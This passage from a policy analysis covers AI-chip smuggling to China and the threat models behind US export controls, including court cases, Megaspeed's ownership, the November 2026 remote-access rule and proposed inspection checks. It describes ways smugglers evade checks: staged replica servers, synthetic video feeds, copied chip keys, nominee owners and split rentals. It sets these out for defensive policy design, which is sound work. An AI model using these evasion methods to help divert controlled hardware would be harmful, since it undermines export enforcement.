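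The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one purchase in detail. Lui ordered 27 servers with H100s for about $7.6 million, and a packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an associate allegedly emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all 27 had gone to China. It isn't clear why the associate would tell an official this in writing, or what the official did with the information. At the same price, $300 million would buy more than 1,000 servers, or about 8,500 chips.

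Between January and October 2024, two shipping companies in Malaysia paid Earthmade more than $176 million, according to Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*. A freight company normally earns a fee for moving other people's goods. When it pays for the goods itself, it is probably standing in for a buyer who wants to stay hidden. BIS's guidance warns sellers about freight forwarders named as the final destination, and a forwarder that pays for the goods deserves at least as much suspicion. Such a warning would have been useless at Earthmade, whose owner is the defendant, but a bank might have noticed that shipping companies were making the payments.

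A grand jury charged Lui with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money. Prosecutors asked the court to hold him without bail as a flight risk, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Nvidia said in response that smuggling was "a losing proposition".

### What the cases add to the threat model

| Case | Unit moved | Value | Insider role | Check that failed |
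|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 400 chips | About $3.9 million | Owner of a licensed distributor | Seller's check on the customer |
| Operation Gatekeeper | H100 and H200 chips | $160 million, including goods stopped | None reported | Check on the buyer's money; cargo description |
| Super Micro | Whole servers | $2.5 billion sold, at least $510 million of it diverted in three weeks | Co-founder and a Taiwan manager | Shipment holds and company audits |
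| Thailand | Whole servers, none delivered | $170 million for the first order | None | None: the seller and the chip designer stopped both orders |
| Taiwan | 74 whole servers | About $30 million (estimate) | Nvidia manager; two Super Micro employees | Approval to release the chips |
| Malaysia | 102 whole servers, seized | About $25 million | None reported | None for the two seizures: customs stopped them |
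| Earthmade | Whole servers | More than $300 million | Owner of the reseller | Manufacturers' check of end-user papers |

Most of the cases in the table involve whole servers, as Grunewald and Aird expected in 2023. The defendants allegedly shipped them as ordinary freight with ordinary-looking paperwork, despite Huang's argument that such machines are too big to smuggle.

The 2023 forecasts included no estimate for insiders, which now looks like their largest omission. Excluding the failed Thai orders, the Super Micro scheme accounts for more than four-fifths of the value in the table, or about half if only the $510 million is counted. An analyst who models the seller as the defender will therefore misjudge what could be the largest scheme. The seller's compliance staff may be trying to enforce the controls while its sales staff, who may be more senior, work to evade them.

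An insider also makes large orders less risky for outsiders. Suppose a front company has a 30% chance of passing a seller's checks, and each failed attempt alerts investigators. Ordering $100 million worth of servers at those odds would be rash. If an insider raises the chance to 90%, the conspirators can order more and keep ordering. This could explain why the Super Micro intermediary allegedly bought so much from one supplier, whereas the 2023 shell-company scheme spread its purchases over many distributors to limit the damage from any one refusal.

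Threat models need to include inspections as targets. Earlier models mostly covered whether an inspector would visit and how many chips he would sample. In New York, the alleged conspirators had notice of each visit and could choose what the visitor saw. Under those conditions, a clean inspection is weak evidence, because a smuggler with good replicas may be nearly as likely to pass as an honest customer.

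Freight companies appear in nearly every case, and several did more than transport goods. One allegedly repacked servers to hide what they were, another helped to finance Hsu's purchases, and two paid Earthmade. The Californian case of August 2025 also involved freight forwarders in Malaysia and Singapore, as The Straits Times notes. Some may not have known about the smuggling, since forwarders routinely repack and reroute goods for customers. But Harithas's proposal that approved freight companies report missing consignments relies on their honesty, and a company that shares in the profits will report that everything arrived.

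### Only the schemes that investigators caught

All of this evidence comes from detected schemes, and detection is not random. If half of 200 schemes involved an insider, investigators might catch 30 of those 100, because a cooperative employer can hand over an employee's email, but only 10 of the other 100. Three-quarters of the detected schemes would then involve insiders. If insiders are instead better at hiding and the rates are reversed, the share would be a quarter. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, so the table is good evidence that insiders take part, but not of how often they do.

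Prosecutors also favour cases they can prove. The Thai group discussed its plans in writing, and Sun worked in front of cameras. Smugglers who speak in person and avoid cameras are less likely to end up in court, and their methods may be better. The Thai case is also misleading because a failed order leaves the seller with a suspicious email to hand over, while a successful forgery looks like an ordinary sale.

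The known cases cover only a fraction of the estimated trade. At the prices above, the Super Micro, Gatekeeper and Earthmade schemes together involve somewhat more than 60,000 chips, even if every allegation is true and every server reached China. That is about one-seventh of Epoch's median estimate through 2025. The comparison is rough because Epoch extrapolated from some of the same cases, and because Megaspeed, which has not been convicted of any crime, makes up a large part of Epoch's list.

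Charges also lag behind the smuggling they describe. David Rybicki, an export lawyer at the firm K&L Gates, told Gerut that most investigations take years, so current ones may not lead to charges for several more. The Earthmade charges of 2026 mostly describe methods from 2023 and 2024, when smugglers mainly sought A100s and H100s and Malaysia did not yet require permits. A smuggler starting in 2026 could also read the indictments and learn that warehouse cameras can record people changing labels.

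Almost none of the final buyers have been charged. An FBI official said that Lui had sold to the Chinese government, which would be the clearest sign yet of a state customer, while prosecutors in the Hsu case declined to speculate about one. Tom's Hardware reports that servers in the Super Micro case went to the technology company Alibaba, which denies receiving them. The defendants are mostly resellers, brokers and employees who were within reach of a US or Taiwanese court and had good reason to fear discovery. None of the charges describes an attack on a chip's firmware or keys, but the chips had no location lock, so the cases do not show what a Chinese laboratory would do with chips that had one.

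## Late 2026: hidden owners, rented computing power and changed export rules

Prosecutors have charged almost none of the Chinese buyers, but some of them appear by name in China's own purchasing records. C4ADS (2026), the group that mapped shipments through Southeast Asia, combined these records with trade data and corporate records in a 9 September study. It found three ways restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users: universities and research institutes buy them directly, traders ship them through nearby countries, and companies with obscure owners import them into the region in bulk.

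### Universities that buy in the open

The purchasing records cover 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. In that period, universities and institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million renminbi ($1.7 million), an average of about $30,000 each, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). The chips were often a small part of an order that covered many products and suppliers, which makes them hard for US officials to notice. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

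Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers, so the finding matters because of who bought them. Costello (2026) found many more such buyers in a study of over 3,800 military and government purchasing records for the data company WireScreen. He traced 374 companies in the trade, including state-owned enterprises, shell companies and commercial middlemen. In many cases, the army sought Nvidia products by name in notices on its official procurement channels. Chinese vendors break no Chinese law by selling the chips, according to GZERO Media. A buyer who advertises for a banned product does not fear discovery, so these institutions belong in the openly adversarial class.

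The trade data show 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is slightly less than the price of one H100 server in the Earthmade case. The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner (2025) had earlier found six shipments through Vietnam and Malaysia, worth $642,060 in total, some of which may be among the 50.

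C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention. This count misses servers that a smuggler declares as "computer components". At $40,000 a chip, $13.4 million would buy 335 chips, while Epoch's median estimate through 2025 was 466,000. The 50 shipments are therefore good evidence of which routes traders use, but very weak evidence of how much they move.

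### Who owns Megaspeed

C4ADS also investigated Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that makes up a large part of Epoch's list of suspected cases. Press reports describe it as Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS concluded that its ultimate beneficial owners (the people who control a company, even if others are named on the paperwork) may have ties to China.

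According to Thairath Online, Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a large Chinese gaming company. About five months after the October 2022 controls, 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company owned by Megaspeed's founder. In November 2023, that company sold it to a Singapore shell company, whose Singaporean owner is now Megaspeed's chief executive. BIS's licence requirement for foreign companies with Chinese parents took effect the same month. The timing suggests that the sales may have been a response to the controls, but companies also change hands for other reasons.

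None of these sales was illegal in itself. The 2023 rule applies according to where a company or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Megaspeed was free to buy controlled chips for use in Malaysia if the Singaporean really owns it and runs it from Singapore. If he holds the shares for a company in China, every purchase needed a licence that BIS would normally have refused. If a Chinese citizen owns Megaspeed personally, it has no Chinese parent company, so whether it needed a licence would depend on where its real headquarters are.

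In October 2025 a letter from Senator Cotton's office, drawing on a press report, described near-empty offices in Singapore and Malaysia whose few employees rarely saw the executives. Most of the executives were based in China, and the chief executive lived in Shanghai. Nvidia denied that year that the Singapore company had any ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. That denial is hard to reconcile with the company's origin as a subsidiary of 7Road, though it could be true of the current shareholders.

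GZERO Media reports that Megaspeed joined Nvidia's cloud partner programme in 2023 and named the Chinese technology company Alibaba as one of its "anchor partners". This is weak evidence of hidden ownership, because a cloud company that planned to rent chips to Chinese customers would want a partner like Alibaba, and few people at the time thought such rentals were illegal.

### The 240,000 chips and what investigators have found

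In the most serious allegation, the news site The Information reported that a network of companies in China and Singapore moved about 240,000 H100, H200 and A100 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. It linked Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix to the network. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Outlook India.

The figure of 240,000 chips is hard to reconcile with the import records. Malaysian and Indonesian customs data show that Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips. More than half were Blackwell chips, which are not among the types The Information listed, so fewer than 68,000 could have been part of the 240,000. Even if Megaspeed sent all of those to China, the network would have needed more than 170,000 chips from elsewhere. Other companies may have supplied them, the customs data may be incomplete, or the alleged figure may be too high.

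Tom's Hardware reports that BIS inspectors who visited Megaspeed's Malaysian site in late 2024 found servers still in shipping crates when they should have been running. It also reports that US officials noticed the company had imported more chips than its known data centres could hold. At roughly a megawatt for every 800 chips, 136,000 chips would need about 170 megawatts. Servers in crates may be on their way to China or waiting for a delayed data centre. Nvidia later said that it had located substantially all of the chips.

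In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments described their own investigation in a joint statement, which Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) summarises. They opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list a month later, and the Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation. According to The Korea Times, Singaporean officials helped US officials inspect Megaspeed's premises and question a former executive in 2025, but did not find enough evidence to charge her. US authorities suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, an allegation China calls groundless. If they are right, a state may have been behind the purchases, and the threat model would have to assume that Megaspeed could use a state's money and laboratories.

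Singapore is still investigating whether someone made false declarations about server purchases. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that Megaspeed's chips never entered the country and that Singapore does not enforce US export controls. A case there would therefore be about deceiving a supplier and might not establish where the chips went.

Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it complies with the controls, but BIS added it and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, as The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports. Exporters need a licence to send these companies anything the export rules cover, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. BIS's stated reason is a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's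 *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred.

The entries for the Singapore and Thai companies give "7Road International" as another name, so BIS evidently sees some connection to the former parent. But the listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and it probably made little difference to the company's supply of Nvidia chips. The list also identifies companies by name, so a new company with different shareholders would not be on it until investigators worked out who was behind it.

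### Place, owner and use

Diversion can involve a chip's location, owner or use, and the accusations against Megaspeed involve all three. A defence against one kind of diversion can be useless against another. The table applies the five parts of a threat model to the reseller's 800 chips in three situations.

| | Smuggled into China | In Malaysia with a concealed Chinese owner | In Malaysia, rented openly to a Chinese company |
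|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | The chips and all their computing power | The chips and all their computing power | Computing time until the contract ends |
| Adversary | The reseller and his customer | The real owner and the person who lends a name | Nobody, if the rental is lawful |
| Route | A lawful sale, then a border crossing | A sale on false ownership papers | A contract and a network connection |
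| Capability | Unlimited physical access | Physical access, but within reach of local inspectors | Remote access only |
| Consequence of failure | China has the computing power for the life of the chips | The owner has it until someone exposes him | The customer keeps what it trained but can lose the machines |

Location tests don't reveal a concealed owner. The chips answer a landmark server in Singapore on time, and an inspector finds them running there with the right serial numbers. The false statement is in a company register, so investigators have to trace shares and payments instead of servers. The owner can also move the chips to China later, more easily than the reseller did, because he doesn't have to deceive whoever runs the data centre.

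A tenant never touches the hardware, so he can't open a chip to copy its key, and most of the research on physical tampering doesn't apply to him. The data centre can also cut him off at any time. But what he makes with the chips can easily leave the country. Fortune (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal report about Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models there on Nvidia chips and take the finished models home.

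Rentals can be as large as the biggest smuggling orders. Tom's Hardware reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented 2,300 Blackwell chips through a Jakarta company, and that lawyers considered this completely legal. The chips filled 32 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, which would have been very hard to smuggle. In Johor, Malaysia's main data-centre region, Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of capacity, according to an S&P Global study cited by The Korea Times.

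### A worldwide licence that BIS never enforced

Several rule changes since January 2025 have altered which of these arrangements are legal. The table shows how the rules treated four transactions involving advanced chips. It leaves out the worldwide rule of January 2025 because BIS never enforced it.

| Period | H200s sold to China | Sale to an ordinary Malaysian buyer | Sale abroad to a company with a Chinese parent | Large rental abroad to a Chinese company |
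|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to May 2025 | Licence, normally refused | No licence | Licence, normally refused | Widely treated as legal |
| May 2025 to January 2026 | Licence, normally refused until a change of policy in December | No licence | Licence, though some companies doubted it | Widely treated as legal |
| January to November 2026 | Licence, decided case by case | No licence | Licence, as BIS confirmed in May | Widely treated as legal |
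| From 19 November 2026 | Licence, decided case by case | Licence, decided case by case | Licence | Licence, decided case by case |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions for buyers in trusted countries and for approved data centres. It also controlled the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed AI models. The reseller in the earlier example would have needed a licence or an exception before his distributor could ship anything. BIS could then have investigated his supposed end user before the servers left the seller.

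Industry and US allies objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the reseller's purchase was again legal without a licence. Companies had expected to start complying on 15 May. The alleged Super Micro scheme was busiest just before that date, from late April to mid-May 2025, though this may be a coincidence.

Abandoning the rule also created an apparently unintended problem. The January 2025 rule had moved the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad to a different section of the regulations. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that when BIS stopped enforcing the new rule, companies asked whether the older requirement still applied. If it did not, a Chinese company could have bought chips through a Malaysian subsidiary and would have had no reason to hide its ownership.

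A year later, on 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence wherever it is located. During the intervening year, a prosecutor would have found it harder to prove that a seller knew an unlicensed sale to such a company was illegal.

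### Licensed H200s

In December 2025 the United States began to allow sales of the H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into the regulations in January, with conditions including a limit on volume and checks on customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of about 880,000 chips, including H200s and AMD's roughly comparable MI325X, according to records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

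The approved chips would provide more computing power than Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s, less than 5% of the approved total, had arrived by November.

A Chinese company that can buy a licensed H200 has little reason to pay a smuggler for one. It still has a reason to smuggle Blackwell chips or rent them abroad, because they are about two and a half times as powerful. Buyers who would fail the customer checks also need smugglers, although the Pentagon has identified ties between some approved buyers and the Chinese military.

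Legal sales also make smuggled chips harder to recognise. Before December 2025, an H200 in a Chinese data centre was there illegally, whoever owned it. Now an investigator has to check its serial number against the licensed shipments. A smuggler can claim that H200s came from a licensed shipment, and the claim will become more believable as more licensed chips arrive.

### The rule of November 2026

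BIS put the next major change on public display on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Its press statement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that a recent executive order prescribes for AI.)

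The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally abolishes the worldwide licence requirement of January 2025 and adds two narrower ones. Under the broader of these, exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that gives "a significant volume of computing power", directly or through someone else, to a company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

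A volume is significant if the chips' combined total processing performance, the score from the 2023 rule, is above 12 million. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes this conversion from TechCrunch. The reseller's 800 chips would just exceed the limit if they were H100s. About 300 of the newest Blackwell chips would reach it, and INF Tech's rental in Jakarta was more than seven times that size.

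The limit applies to a single data centre or to linked ones, which share resources and work as a unit. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites seems to stay within the rule. It could use those 7,000 chips to run models for many users, but if it connected the sites to train one large model, they would count as linked. The rule should therefore hinder training large models more than running them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) predicts that the limit and the method of adding up sites will be among the main subjects of public comment.

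The licence requirement continues after delivery. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence then, even if it had no part in the original export. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, so a Chinese online shop can still rent chips to recommend products to its customers.

To show that it did not know of a forbidden use, the exporter has to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. These checks have to cover direct and indirect control by anyone in the restricted countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre won't provide the information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This gives data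 centres a reason to ask about hidden owners. Under the 2023 rule, they had that reason only when they resold or moved chips.

BIS also now requires a licence for sales of advanced chips to buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. It will decide each application partly on how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with US officials, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for preapproved companies.

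If the reseller with 100 servers works in Malaysia, he now has to deceive BIS before the distributor ships them. Previously, he could buy them legally and commit his first export offence only when he sent them on. His forged papers may still deceive BIS, but an official who sees applications from many sellers could notice the same data centre in several of them.

In 2023, Grunewald and Aird named four of these five countries as likely routes. They also named India, Taiwan and the Philippines, which are not among the five. C4ADS found shipments through India. Commerce can add more countries.

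Buyers with a US parent company are exempt from the five-country requirement, provided someone files the required monthly reports. The exemption spares large American cloud companies a lot of paperwork. It also gives smugglers a reason to use a US company as the parent, and the defendants in Florida, Houston and Los Angeles already had US companies.

### Rentals before November 2026

BIS describes the control on rentals as a "logical extension of existing controls", but it also claims that large rentals to Chinese companies have needed a licence since 2023. It argues that the 2023 rule restricted exports "for" a company headquartered in China, and that chips in a Malaysian data centre are for a Chinese company if it rents them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), this claim surprised many companies because the 2023 rule never expressly mentioned rented computing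 power.

BIS had earlier advised otherwise. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes it as saying that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which suggests it thought it needed new legislation. Morrison Foerster call the claims about past rentals contestable, and a court may eventually have to decide.

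The dispute could discourage data centres from applying for licences. A data centre that already rents above the limit to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. To apply, it has to tell BIS about a rental that BIS thinks was always illegal. Cautious operators might end the contract instead, but others might keep renting without telling BIS. They would then join the covertly adversarial class because of a rental they had good reason to think was legal.

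### Where the demand could go

Easy access to rented computing power had probably reduced chip smuggling. National Law Review reports that Chinese demand moved to data centres in neighbouring countries, and suggests there was little reason to divert chips when the same computing power could be offered apparently within the law. If that is right, the November rule will push some of this demand back towards smugglers and concealed owners. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips supplied a fifth of China's computing power, which gives an idea of how much demand is involved.

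Chinese AI companies expected the rule and tried to secure capacity at overseas data centres before it came out, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Nvidia had lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States. According to GZERO Media, after the rule came out Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These figures would help catch a company that imports far more chips than it can run.

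A Chinese laboratory that still wants to rent on a large scale could use a front company as the tenant, just as smugglers use one as the buyer. A start-up in Singapore might claim to rent 2,000 chips for its own use and pass the login details to the laboratory in Shanghai. The rule covers such indirect access, but the data centre has to discover it. It is better placed to do so than a distributor, because it sees payments and network traffic every month, whereas a distributor may never hear from the buyer again. It also depends on future deliveries from Nvidia, so it has more to lose than a reseller who plans to close his company after a few orders. But it earns money from the tenant and has little reason to look closely once the paperwork is in order.

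## 2025–2026: why the models needed updating, and the requirements that follow

Since 2025, court cases, laboratory attacks and large rentals of chips abroad have undermined five assumptions in the early threat models.

| Assumption | What tested it | Requirement that changes |
|---|---|---|
| The seller is honest | Prosecutors charged a Super Micro co-founder with helping a front company | Someone with no stake in the sale must approve large orders |
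| Inspectors see real machines | Super Micro defendants allegedly staged replica servers for audits | Inspectors must get a signed reply from every chip they sample |
| The holder of the hardware is trustworthy | Researchers copied a server processor's attestation key with equipment costing under $1,000 | Chips must protect their keys from a holder with a laboratory |
| Diverted computing power moves by known routes | Chinese companies rented chips abroad instead of importing them | Controls must cover large rentals as well as shipments |
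| The seller knows who owns the buyer | Investigators suspect that Megaspeed's owners have ties to China | Sellers must trace who controls a buyer, and check again after the sale |

The evidence is stronger against some of these assumptions than others. Researchers demonstrated the key theft on real machines, and Intel and AMD did not dispute it. The rentals were publicly known, and in February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers. But nobody has publicly established who controls Megaspeed, and the Super Micro co-founder has pleaded not guilty.

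A threat model requires less proof than a criminal conviction, because a seller can decide whether to require a second approval without proving that a particular executive broke the law. On a $40 million order, a second approval adds little work, so even a small chance that an executive is dishonest is reason enough to require it.

### What should trigger a revision

A threat model needs revising when an event changes the asset, adversary, route, capability or consequences enough to change a requirement. A new rule can make a revision necessary by changing what counts as diversion, as the November 2026 rule did for large rentals to Chinese companies. A data centre that provides such a rental without a licence now belongs in the threat model as an adversary.

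The supply of legal chips can change without a new rule. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia told investors it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China. A Chinese company that was waiting for licensed chips now has more reason to look for smuggled ones.

Each new generation of chips changes both what can be diverted and the defences against diversion. Because Nvidia's monitoring service can't verify Hopper chips cryptographically, a requirement for signed replies through that service would exclude every H100 and H200 already abroad. The vulnerability model therefore needs a separate entry for each generation, kept for as long as anyone uses those chips.

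A published attack matters if it makes tampering worthwhile. Suppose an attack on the 800 chips worth $32 million costs $2 million to develop. It breaks even when the work on each chip costs

($32 million − $2 million) / 800 = $37,500

For an adversary with 800 chips, a new technique that cuts the cost of this work from $50,000 to $5,000 makes the attack profitable, so any requirement that relied on the old cost has to change. A cut from $90,000 to $60,000 doesn't require a change, because the attack is still unprofitable.

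A new case should prompt a revision if the defendants did something the model excluded or omitted. Another shell company with forged papers would not require one, but replica servers in a warehouse would, because they require a different kind of inspection. A model may need revision even when there are no new cases, since charges can come years after the smuggling.

The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require security mechanisms on exported AI chips, has gone through several versions. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan and one of the Act's sponsors, offered one in June as an addition to the annual defence bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). It would require the Commerce Department to assess possible improvements within two years of enactment and then annually for three years. The text lists "updating and clarifying relevant vulnerability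 and threat models" among the research that Commerce could support. Each assessment would also have to estimate what it would cost an adversary to defeat the protections at scale, which analysts need for the break-even calculation.

If the bill becomes law in December 2026, the first of these assessments is due in December 2028. The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks came out just a month apart in 2025. A yearly review would help collect small changes, but it would be too slow as the only trigger for updating the models.

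### Ten checks and how to get around them

In August 2026 IAPS published a menu of ten checks that could be in place within about a year. Avellar and Grunewald rated each against well-resourced buyers linked to a state, commercial buyers who use shell companies, and brokers who exist mainly to supply banned destinations. They rated a check "high" if all of these adversaries would find it hard to evade, "medium" if a sophisticated one could evade it, and "low" if one with moderate resources could defeat it alone. The ratings are their own untested judgements.

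| Check | Rating | Whom it is most likely to stop | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | An exporter who sells directly to a banned customer | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | High | A broker or front company that gets no warning | Replicas, if there is warning |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | A front company that can't fake a live feed | Synthetic video, or real video of replicas |
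| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | A front company that can't fake a live feed | Synthetic video, or real video of replicas |
| Random return of chips | High | A broker who has sent the whole order to China | Bringing back a few chips in time |
| Delay-based location check | High | A holder who has to keep chips online and can't copy their keys | Copied keys; chips still in crates |
| Stricter customer checks | Medium | A shell company with traceable owners | A person who lends a name to the real owner |
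| Audits of customer checks | Medium | A seller that cuts corners | A seller that leaves customers off its reports |
| Comparing declared use with the buyer's business | Low | An implausible buyer, such as a property company | A front company with a plausible business |
| Audits of rented computing power | Medium | A tenant that rents too much from one provider | Splitting the rental among providers |

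The high rating for on-site inspections assumes a much more careful inspection than the ones described in the Super Micro indictment. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one of the defendants posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. They recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the people they meet against a list submitted in advance, confirm that the equipment works and examine the labels for tampering. As a stronger test, they suggest a cryptographic reply from a powered-on chip.

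The proposed inspection procedure could give smugglers advance warning, though. Before a visit, the company would be asked to upload its inventory, a plan of its racks and the names of the staff who will guide the inspectors. A smuggler would know from this request that inspectors are coming. BIS could avoid this by collecting the documents at delivery and requiring regular updates, so that inspectors can arrive without asking for anything first.

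For random returns, the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send the selected chips by established courier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. BIS could lend replacements from a reserve stock. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, because each office would need secure storage and staff who can spot a replica or a swapped serial number.

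The high rating seems too generous against a well-organised state-linked buyer. A flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so two days may be enough to bring back one module, and the courier's records would show only where the package was last shipped from. The method is more reliable when BIS asks for 20 modules at once, or for one from a rack of 72 chips that the holder would have to shut down and partly dismantle.

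### Synthetic video

Video inspections reduce travel but let the adversary control what the auditor sees. Avellar and Grunewald warn that software could generate a fake live feed of a compliant data centre while the real one is empty. They propose that the auditor control the encrypted connection and make unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular server. Fixed cameras could carry a cryptographic certificate in their hardware, and each could be placed in view of another to record any tampering. Laser scanners could monitor the same space, as they do in some nuclear inspection systems, so an adversary would have to fake data from several kinds of sensor at once.

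These measures work better against fake footage than against fake servers. A certificate proves which camera took the pictures, but not whether they show a real server or a replica. Opening the server exposes a replica only if it is hollow or crude. The auditor should also choose a number during the call and have the chip on screen sign it, though a copied key could still produce a valid signature.

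A smuggler may not need synthetic video. One auditor in the Super Micro case allegedly accepted photographs and recordings from a defendant. A video check prevents this if the auditor chooses when it happens and where the camera points.

A more basic limit is that checking the sites a company declares can miss chips that never reached them, unless the inspector starts from the seller's invoices. Nuclear inspections had a similar problem. Avellar and Grunewald recount that the International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme.

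### Customers and tenants

Stricter customer checks would cover a buyer's owners, executives, subsidiaries and data-centre addresses. Commercial screening services can compare these with sanctions lists and company records. This works when the real owner is named in some register. If Megaspeed's registered owner holds his shares for someone else, a more thorough search of the register will still not reveal the real owner. Payments are a better lead, because the real owner usually has to provide the money.

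Auditors of these checks need to know which customers to look at. Exporters would report every customer above some threshold, so a dishonest exporter could leave a customer out. Avellar and Grunewald propose using software to compare the reports with licences and shipping records. This would catch an exporter that files no report on a large customer, but not one that splits the customer's order among five companies.

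Their audit of rented computing power adds up the operations that a cloud company has supplied to each customer:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

The November 2026 rule sets its limit at about 750 H100s available to a customer, but the proposed audit measures total operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation, 500 H100s rented for 40 days perform about 7 × 10²³ operations, and so do 2,000 rented for 10 days. The audit gives the same total for both, although only the rental of 2,000 chips exceeds the limit. Avellar and Grunewald, writing before the rule existed, distinguish total operations from available capacity. An auditor checking compliance with the rule has to record the largest number of chips a customer could use at once.

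### What BIS can afford to check

Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as underfunded and hampered by outdated technology. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, but they think this would still leave a gap. They would therefore give much of the work to exporters and to private auditors accredited by BIS, though no such accreditation system exists yet.

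Private auditors would add staff but could bring back the dishonest-seller problem, as the allegedly "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case suggests. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor who asks awkward questions may lose business. BIS could instead assign auditors at random and collect the fee itself.

The Chip Security Act would not pay for many inspections either. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), assumes that BIS would add ten employees at an average of $240,000 a year each, for a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. CNAS's random inspection programme alone would have cost about $11 million a year, more than four times as much as these ten employees.

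CBO also expects that companies asked for information about chips would have it readily available. But Jensen Huang told the Senate that Nvidia's supply chain was too complicated to track. If he is right, companies can easily report their own customers, but many will not know who ends up operating the chips.

To save money, Avellar and Grunewald suggest using delay checks everywhere, video when something looks wrong, and visits for high-risk exports and serious anomalies. A company that has copied its chips' keys would pass the first check and might never face the others, so BIS would need to visit some sites at random, regardless of the delay check's result. With 500 foreign sites and 25 random visits a year, each site has a 5% annual chance of a visit, well below the 20% at which the reseller in the earlier example loses interest. Random returns could make up much of the difference, because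 shipping a module costs about $50.

### From guidance to something a seller can fail

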